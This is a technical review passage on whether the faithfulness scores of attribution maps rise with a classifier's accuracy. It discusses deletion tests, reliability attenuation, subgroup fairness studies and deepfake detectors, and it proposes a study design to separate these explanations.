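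The faithfulness test requires the same choice of class. If the map and the test both use "wolf", the single-deletion score is 1. If the map explains "wolf" but the test records the "dog" logit, the score is −1, even though the map is perfect. This mismatch can't happen on correct predictions, so a study that mapped the predicted class and tested the true class would find better scores on right answers even if the maps were equally good on wrong ones.

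With two classes, each class's lead is the negative of the other's, so a signed method such as occlusion gives the same single-deletion score for either class, as long as the map and the test match. Grad-CAM loses this symmetry because it discards negative values. Deletion curves also lose it because switching the class reverses the order of removal.

Using the predicted class for both the map and the test best fits the definition of faithfulness, which concerns the output the network gave. But this choice can confound studies of competence. If a detector misses most fakes from one generator, most maps for that generator explain the answer "real", while most maps for an easily detected generator explain "fake". Any difference in faithfulness between maps for the two answers would then look like an effect of competence.

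### Right and wrong answers to questions about images

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports faithfulness scores separately for right and wrong answers. It tests vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write a reply, so the results are only indirect evidence about image classifiers. The paper introduces an attribution method, VTRACE, and compares it with seven existing methods.

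The model wrote out its reasoning and a final answer to each question, and the researchers kept this response fixed. They then blurred parts of the image in order of importance and recorded the probability the model still assigned to its response. In a second setting, they ranked and removed words of the question as well as image patches. The test measures how faithfully an explanation accounts for the model's own response, not how much it overlaps with regions marked by people.

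The table shows the difference in scores between right and wrong answers, averaged over three collections of questions. For both deletion and insertion, a positive number means the score was better on right answers.

| Method | Image only, deletion | Image only, insertion | Image and text, deletion | Image and text, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | +0.038 | −0.032 | +0.009 | −0.012 |
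| HETA | +0.042 | −0.017 | −0.013 | −0.033 |
| FlowTracer | +0.056 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.027 |
| IFR | +0.049 | −0.012 | −0.013 | −0.034 |
| Attention rollout | +0.048 | −0.009 | −0.023 | −0.039 |
| AttnLRP | +0.047 | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.044 |
| FlashTrace | +0.051 | −0.008 | −0.009 | −0.024 |
| VTRACE | +0.065 | +0.008 | +0.004 | −0.013 |

Image-only deletion gives better scores for right answers than for wrong ones, for every method on every collection, with differences from 0.017 to 0.089. The other three columns mostly show better scores for wrong answers.

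Yuan and colleagues rescale every curve to run between 0 and 1, so a higher starting likelihood can't by itself explain these differences. But wrong responses may persist through more blurring, which would raise both curves regardless of the map, as may have happened with ResNet-50. That would worsen the deletion scores and improve the insertion scores, and seven of the eight methods show this pattern in the image-only test.

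Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score cancels any shift that affects both equally. In the image-only test, the difference is higher for right answers than for wrong ones with all eight methods, by 0.006 to 0.073. When the test also includes the question's words, it is higher for wrong answers with all eight, by 0.003 to 0.062. Perhaps the model relies more on the question's wording when it is wrong, which would leave less for an image map to explain, but these scores can't confirm that.

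The split also has limits as a test of competence. A response is marked right or wrong by its final answer alone, but the faithfulness score covers all the reasoning before it, much of which may be sound even when the answer is wrong. Right and wrong answers come from different questions, which probably differ in difficulty and in how much they depend on the image. The published averages have no uncertainty intervals, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are reliable.

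Yuan and colleagues instead used the split to check whether VTRACE beats the other methods both when the model is right and when it is wrong, and found that it does.

### Scores that differ between classes

The replacement value used in a deletion test can favour one class. Suppose a network has learned to associate flat input with class 0. Replacing parts of a class-0 example with a flat value then leaves the prediction intact or strengthens it. The deletion curve starts and ends high, so even a perfect map may produce little or no fall.

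*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) found large differences of this kind in networks that classify time series, which are sequences of measurements. The study tested five attribution methods on two network designs and four public datasets. To compute the degradation score, the researchers removed points in order from least to most important, then repeated the process in the opposite order, and averaged the difference between the two probability curves. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

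They also propose a score that penalises differences between classes. For two classes with average scores D₀ and D₁, it is

adjusted score = average score − ½ |D₁ − D₀|

If the two classes have equally many examples, as in the study's samples, the adjusted score is the score of the worse class. On the FordA dataset, occlusion maps for one network had an average score of 0.130 and an adjusted score of 0.005 when zeros replaced the removed points. One class must therefore have scored about 0.255 and the other about 0.005, although the network was 94% accurate overall.

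Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain replacement values with certain classes. Their tests with different constants fit this idea, since the best constant varied with the dataset and the network. But the low-scoring class could also have had worse maps, and removal scores alone can't distinguish between these two causes. The overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the network was worse at recognising that class.

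In the follow-up *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated artificial time series in which the informative part was known. Each series had 150 points of random noise with one added feature: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. The feature was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0, which gave eight datasets. They scored each map by the degradation score and by how well it overlapped the feature.

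Overlap was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. For example, one network was 99.7% accurate on sine waves of different strengths, and all three attribution methods overlapped the feature better in class 1. With zeros as the replacement, their degradation scores were 0.51 to 0.78 for class 0 but only −0.07 to 0.23 for class 1. Across datasets and classes, the average rank correlation between the two measures was between −0.18 and 0.29.

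This result shows that a removal score can rank two classes in the opposite order from a ranking by how well the map finds the relevant part of the input, even in a very simple task that the network has nearly mastered. It doesn't prove that the degradation score was wrong, because overlap with a planted feature is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Baer and colleagues note that a network may recognise a level shift by the points where the level changes, and a faithful map would then miss most of the shift.

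Baer and colleagues expect the same to happen with images, but they tested only time series, and the question remains open. Detectors of synthetic images seem especially vulnerable because the replacement itself can raise the "fake" score.

There is little direct evidence on how explanation faithfulness varies by class in image classifiers. In the 2019 CIFAR-10 study by Tomsett and colleagues, frog images stood out from other classes, scoring better or worse depending on the order of removal. Poolpol and colleagues calculated scores for each of the three classes in their breast MRI study but published only the average.

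### Subgroups of people

Fairness researchers also study whether explanation quality differs between groups of people. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, imagine a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. If its explanations revealed this for men but wrongly pointed to symptoms for women, doctors would distrust the model only when treating men, and women would receive more wrong diagnoses.

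The two main studies, both from 2022, used tables of personal data, not images. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues examined predictions of income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They explained each complex model with a simpler one trained to imitate it, and defined fidelity as how closely the two models' outputs agree. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between subgroups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average.

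This is a weaker standard than faithfulness as applied to saliency maps, because an imitation can give the same outputs for different reasons, but it still has practical consequences. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the imitation approves the same share of men but 50% of women. An auditor who looks only at the imitation will see a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the error in the apparent gap equals the difference between the two groups' average errors.

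Dai and colleagues tested feature attributions more directly. They compared six attribution methods across groups defined by sex or race, using three datasets on credit, school performance and reoffending. Their main measure was the prediction gap on unimportant features, meaning all features outside the top five. A smaller gap is better. For logistic regression, where the true weights are known, they also checked how many of the five features with the largest weights were in the explanation's top five.

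The prediction gap differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and method, 7 of which involved a neural network. In the check against known weights, the difference was significant in only 2 of 18 combinations.

Eleven significant results is well above the about two expected by chance in 36 independent tests, but these tests weren't independent, since they reused the same data and models. Each test compared only five random splits of the data, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.008. No result could survive the standard Bonferroni correction for 36 tests, which would require a p-value of 0.0014 or less.

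One result also shows that a group difference can arise without any difference in the explanations. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability p. Its gradient for each person is p(1 − p) times the weights, so a gradient explanation ranks the features in the same order for everyone. On the credit data, the check against known weights therefore found no difference between the sexes (a p-value of 1.0), but the prediction gap differed significantly (0.032).

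The noise affected the same features with the same weights in both groups, so it changed the weighted total by similar amounts. The difference between the groups must come from chance or saturation. If the model was more confident about one sex, that group would get a better score from the same ranking.

These group differences link faithfulness to competence only if the model is also less accurate for the group with the worse score. Even then, the cause may be hard to identify. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that observational data can't establish whether explanations are fair without assumptions about cause and effect. For photographs, a researcher could at least rule out differences in confidence, which probably affected the credit result, by comparing groups on which the model is equally confident but not equally accurate.

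## Why faithfulness scores could rise with competence

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, the single-deletion score of Grad-CAM maps rises with a detector's AUC across 20 generators, with a correlation of +0.94. The most obvious explanation is that the maps are better where the detector is better. The score compares a map with a set of measured drops, so it can also fall because the drops are unreliable or because the map explains a class the detector didn't predict. The generators that the detector struggles with may also leave a different kind of evidence. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the paper reports no test that separates them, so the case for each is mostly inference.

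### Compact evidence

Suppose a detector has learned that face swaps leave a seam around the face. On a face swap, the few patches along the seam affect the output much more than the rest, and even a coarse Grad-CAM grid can mark them. If a generator leaves no seam, the output may depend a little on the lighting, the skin and the background, with no patch mattering much more than any other. A map with one or two broad hot spots then poorly describes how the detector reached its output. If this is right, maps really are less faithful on the groups the detector handles badly.

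*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* offers a similar interpretation and supports it with plots of individual patches. For the face-swap methods simswap and blendface, removing patches that Grad-CAM marks as more important causes larger changes. For pixart, which synthesises whole faces, and wav2lip, which matches a face's lips to a recording, the points form a flat scatter, which could mean either that the map marks the wrong patches or that no patch has much effect. If the compact-evidence explanation is right, the few most important patches should account for a larger share of the total effect where AUC is high. The paper doesn't report that share.

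The marketplace results provide some indirect support. Most maps that passed had a larger advantage on local edits than on fully generated images, even though Kuturin and colleagues had built the detector for fully generated images. Compactness therefore seems to have mattered more than competence in these results.

Low competence also doesn't have to mean a diffuse response, so AUC is at best an indirect measure of how local the evidence is. A detector that calls every face with glasses fake will be close to chance if real and fake faces wear glasses equally often, but its decisions have a compact cause that a map can show. The main detector in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* even has an AUC below 0.5 on three of the 20 generators (0.427 for sadtalker, 0.433 for pixart and 0.470 for wav2lip), so it tends to score their fakes as slightly more real than real frames. Something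 in those fakes may be pushing it towards "real", and a map for "real" might mark that feature well.

### Unreliable measurement

A correlation shrinks when a researcher measures one of the variables badly. Statisticians call this attenuation, and the usual formula is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured drops that comes from the patches' real effects. The rest is noise from the test, which the formula assumes is unrelated to the map. The formula applies to the Pearson correlation and only roughly to rank correlations.

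| Reliability of the drops | Score of a map with a true correlation of 0.6 | Score of a perfect map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

A map could therefore score three times as high on one generator as on another without being any better. Averaging over thousands of images doesn't correct this, because attenuation lowers the expected score of every image.

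Tomsett and colleagues note that repeating the same test adds no information because the maps and the network are deterministic, so removing the same patch in the same way always gives the same drop. Accidental differences come from arbitrary choices, such as filling the patch with blur instead of the mean colour, or placing the grid a few pixels further to the left. If such choices change the order of the patches, the drops are unreliable.

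Reliability could plausibly be lower where a detector is weak, because the replacement itself may disturb the log-odds just as much when the patches' real effects are small. Suppose this disturbance varies between patches with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the real effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. If the detector barely reacts to the image and the real effects have a standard deviation of 0.033, the reliability is only 0.1.

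Reliability would have to fall steeply for this explanation to be enough on its own. A score scales with the square root of reliability, so reliability has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the score, and to a ninth to cut it to a third. The deepfake study doesn't report reliability, so its results can't show whether it fell that far.

Reliability would be fairly easy to measure. For each image, a researcher can compute the drops for all 64 patches of the study's 8 × 8 grid, once with each of two replacements, and correlate the two lists. If the replacements are equally good and their errors are independent, this correlation estimates the reliability. Dividing the map's score by the square root of the reliability then estimates the true correlation. If an occlusion map is made with blur and tested with the mean colour, its score is already the correlation between the two lists, because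 the map's values are the blur drops.

The correction can be too small or too large. Two replacements that share a fault will agree too well, so the reliability will look higher than it is and the correction will be too small. When the reliability is close to zero, dividing by its square root can turn noise into a high score. Moving the grid is a useful second check. The deepfake study's convolutional detectors used 256-pixel images, on which each patch is 32 pixels wide, so a 4-pixel shift leaves most of its content in place. Some of the disagreement after a shift will still be real, because the patches cover slightly different content.

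The existing evidence on reliability is suggestive at most. Tomsett and colleagues correlated AOPC scores from two replacements, but they compared whole maps across images, and the formula needs agreement between patches within an image. The weak marketplace detector's scores were imprecise, which fits the idea that a detector that barely reacts gives unreliable measurements, but the imprecision may instead come from how the scores were normalised.

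A low score can also come from an inaccurate map. RISE and occlusion passed the test on the better marketplace detector, so there was a measurable order of importance that Grad-CAM failed to identify. A study must test several methods to make this comparison, but the +0.94 result comes from Grad-CAM alone.

Maps can be unstable too. In a separate test on 184 images, Kuturin and colleagues compared maps before and after adding slight noise to the input. For three gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, the average worst-case rank correlation was between about −0.09 and 0.09, so in the worst case the two maps' rankings were nearly unrelated. A faithfulness score should not be corrected for this instability, because if the map changes and the detector's response to the patches doesn't, at least one of the maps is wrong.

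### Blank maps and the explained class

If a researcher computes a Grad-CAM map for "fake" on an image that the detector calls real, most of the cells may be negative. The final ReLU sets those cells to zero, which leaves the map blank or nearly blank. The detector may have relied on specific regions to answer "real", but this map can't show them.

Ties also limit the score of a nearly blank map. With only 4 positive patches out of 64, the rank correlation cannot exceed 0.42. A generator whose fakes mostly pass as real would then have a low average score, whatever parts of the image the detector used.

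The test in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* records changes in the probability of "fake", but the paper doesn't state which class its maps explain, what fills a removed patch, or what happens to blank maps. If the maps explained the predicted class, then for every image the model classified as real, the map and the test would use different classes, and a better map would get a more negative score.

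Suppose equally good maps score +s on images that the detector calls fake and −s on images that it calls real. If it calls a share d of a generator's images fake, the average is

average score = s × (2d − 1)

With s = 0.5, the average is 0.45 for a generator if the detector catches 95% of its fakes, and 0 if it catches half. Faithfulness would appear to follow competence almost perfectly, although no map had become worse. This error is hypothetical, and nothing in the paper shows that it happened.

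Any explanation based on the class is hard to rule out with these data. The real frames for all the generators come from one collection, Celeb-DF v2, so AUC differs between generators mainly because the detector gives their fakes different scores. In the paper, the starting probability of "fake" correlates with AUC at 0.998, so across these generators, competence and the strength of the "fake" answer are practically the same variable.

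In the marketplace study, RISE maps without positive relevance coincided with missed fakes on the weak detector but not on the better one. On the better detector, the Grad-CAM variant failed more often on fully generated images, the kind the detector was built to recognise. It returned no valid map for 9 of 60 fully generated images (15%), compared with 7 of 200 edited photographs (3.5%).

Software problems can also produce blank maps. Kuturin and colleagues found that one attention-based method gave an all-zero map for each of 100 images, because the method needs gradients for the attention values and their implementation of the network returned none. A pipeline that scored those maps as zero without flagging them would have recorded the method as a total failure.

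A reanalysis of the existing images could test whether the class explains the correlation. The researcher would compute the map and the drops for the class the detector predicted, then report scores separately for images it called fake and images it called real. Most of the correlation should disappear if the class explains it, but it should remain if maps are better where the detector is competent.

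### The type of forgery

The 20 generators belong to three families. Face-swap methods put one person's face into a picture of another, reenactment methods make a face copy someone else's movements, and whole-face synthesis creates a new face from nothing. The AUC values that *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* lists for its main detector, a convolutional network called Xception, give these averages:

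| Family | Generators | Mean AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 6 | 0.91 | 0.815–0.948 |
| Reenactment | 6 | 0.64 | 0.427–0.822 |
| Whole-face synthesis | 8 | 0.62 | 0.433–0.766 |

(A ninth whole-face generator, rddm, would raise the last mean to 0.63, but the comparison across 20 generators leaves it out.)

The detector has a higher AUC on every face-swap method than on any whole-face generator, as expected given that it was trained on face swaps. But a face swap probably leaves much of its evidence in and around the face, while a whole-face generator produces every pixel and can leave traces anywhere. Coarse maps may therefore get higher faithfulness scores on face swaps because of where the traces are, regardless of how well the detector finds them.

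Differences between the three family averages account for 59% of the variance in the published AUC values. If faithfulness depended only on the family, so that all face swaps had one score and all whole-face generators another, its correlation with AUC could therefore be at most √0.59 ≈ 0.77.

If the correlation of +0.94 was calculated from the AUC values listed for Xception, the overlap between family and competence can't explain all of it. A correlation of that size leaves only 12% of the variance in AUC unexplained (1 − 0.94²), but 41% of the variance lies within families. Faithfulness must therefore account for at least 29 of those 41 percentage points, which means a correlation of at least about 0.84 within families, after allowing each family its own average.

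Finer differences within a family might still matter, because the reenactment methods have the widest range of AUC and don't all change the same parts of the picture. But wav2lip, which should leave its traces mainly around the mouth, is one of the two examples with a flat scatter. Local traces evidently don't produce a good score if the detector doesn't use them.

The correlation is also less certain than the paper's p-value suggests, because some generators belong to the same family. That p-value, below 10⁻⁷, treats the 20 generators as independent observations, but StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and StyleGANXL are successive versions of one design, and detectors may well respond to them similarly. With 20 independent observations, the standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.94 is 0.85 to 0.98. If the generators carry only as much information as six independent observations, the interval widens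 to 0.54 to 0.99. The true correlation would then probably still be positive, but it could be much weaker than 0.94.

For its separate results on the detectors' calibration, the paper computed intervals by resampling whole families, which allows for this dependence, but it reports no such interval for faithfulness. Three families give only ten different resamples, so a convincing interval would need more families of forgery.

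### Why comparisons between networks can have the opposite sign

Under all of these explanations, a more accurate network could still have maps no better than those of a less accurate one. On ImageNet, the best single-deletion scores tended to fall as accuracy rose. Hesse and colleagues suggest that larger networks are harder to attribute correctly because they are more complex. This complexity could include a loss of additivity.

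An additive network computes a separate contribution for each patch and sums them, so removing a patch subtracts exactly its contribution from the output. In a less additive network, the effect of one patch depends on what is in the others. A map has only one number per patch, so it has to divide these joint effects among the patches, and the division may not match the effect of removing each patch alone. Hesse and colleagues don't measure how additive each network is.

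The two self-explaining networks fit this account. BagNet-33, which is nearly additive by design, had by far the highest score. It lost little accuracy without its most important patch, which suggests that its evidence is spread out. So spread-out evidence need not harm the score if the network adds it up. The B-cos network lost the most accuracy without its most important patch, and it also scored higher than ResNet-50. However, both self-explaining networks have their own kind of attribution map, so comparing them with ResNet-50 changes the map as well as the network.

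Additivity can be measured by removing patches in pairs:

interaction(a, b) = drop(a and b together) − drop(a) − drop(b)

The interaction between patches a and b is zero for every pair in an additive network. It is positive if either patch can substitute for the other, as two wheels can for "car", and negative if the network needs both. Sixteen patches form 120 pairs, few enough to measure on a few hundred images. If loss of additivity explains the trade-off, networks with larger interactions should have lower single-deletion scores even when their accuracy is the same.

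With invented numbers, it is easy to see how both signs could occur together:

| | Hard images | Easy images |
|---|---|---|
| Older network, accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Older network, faithfulness score | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Newer network, accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Newer network, faithfulness score | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Within each network, the score is higher on the images the network classifies more accurately, but on either set of images, the more accurate network has the lower score. The easy images might have more compact evidence or more reliable drops, while the newer network is less additive on all the images. The +0.94 is across groups of images and the ImageNet trade-off is across networks, so the two results don't contradict each other.

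### A study that could separate the explanations

The most useful change would be to keep the images fixed and vary the detector. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* did this, but to study calibration rather than faithfulness. It tested two versions of Xception on images from four generators: simswap, blendface, StyleGAN2 and sd2.1. The version trained on face swaps had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.95, and the version trained on reenactment had AUCs of 0.26 to 0.46.

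Scoring the maps from both versions would be a quick first step. But an AUC of 0.26 belongs to a detector that ranks images consistently the wrong way round, not to one that has found nothing. A fuller study would need detectors near 0.5 and at several levels above it:

1. **Detectors.** Train one architecture separately on each of the three families and save several checkpoints from each run. Every kind of forgery then has both strong and weak detectors.
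2. **Images.** Use the same real and fake images for every checkpoint.
3. **Class.** Compute the map and the drops for the predicted class, and record the log-odds so that rounding can't create ties.
4. **Drops.** Use two replacements and two positions of the grid. Repeat the test with 16 patches, because most methods scored close to zero with 64 in the ImageNet study.
5. **Maps.** Test several attribution methods alongside a random map and a centred blob.
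6. **Reporting.** Give the reliability of the drops and the share of blank maps for every group, with scores before and after correction for reliability.
7. **Analysis.** Compare the same image across checkpoints and analyse each family separately. Resample whole identities, since frames of one person aren't independent.

Training detectors on different families of fakes would be particularly informative. A detector trained on whole-face synthesis should be strong on those images and weaker on face swaps. The high faithfulness scores should then move to the whole-face images if competence drives them, but stay with the face swaps if the location of the traces does.

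| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| On fixed images, corrected scores rise with competence for several methods | the maps are more faithful where the detector is competent |
| The rise disappears after correction for reliability | the drops are unreliable for weak detectors |
| The rise appears for maps of "fake" but not for maps of the predicted class | the choice of class lowers the scores |
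| At equal competence, scores still differ between families | the type of forgery matters by itself |

Even if faithfulness scores rose with accuracy across checkpoints, competence might not be the cause, because checkpoints differ in more than accuracy. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* makes the same point about swapping versions of Xception, which rules out the images as an explanation but doesn't isolate competence as the cause. Measuring interactions between patches at each checkpoint would at least show whether the network becomes less additive as it learns.

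The test needs a moderate amount of compute. With 64 patches, two replacements and two grid positions, each image needs 257 runs of the detector, including one on the intact image. Testing 200 images from each of 20 generators at eight checkpoints would take about 8.2 million runs, roughly 14 times the 593,502 frames that the deepfake study scored with Xception. RISE maps, the test with 16 patches and a second architecture would add more runs. The study would need the second architecture to check whether the sign reverses between networks on the same images.
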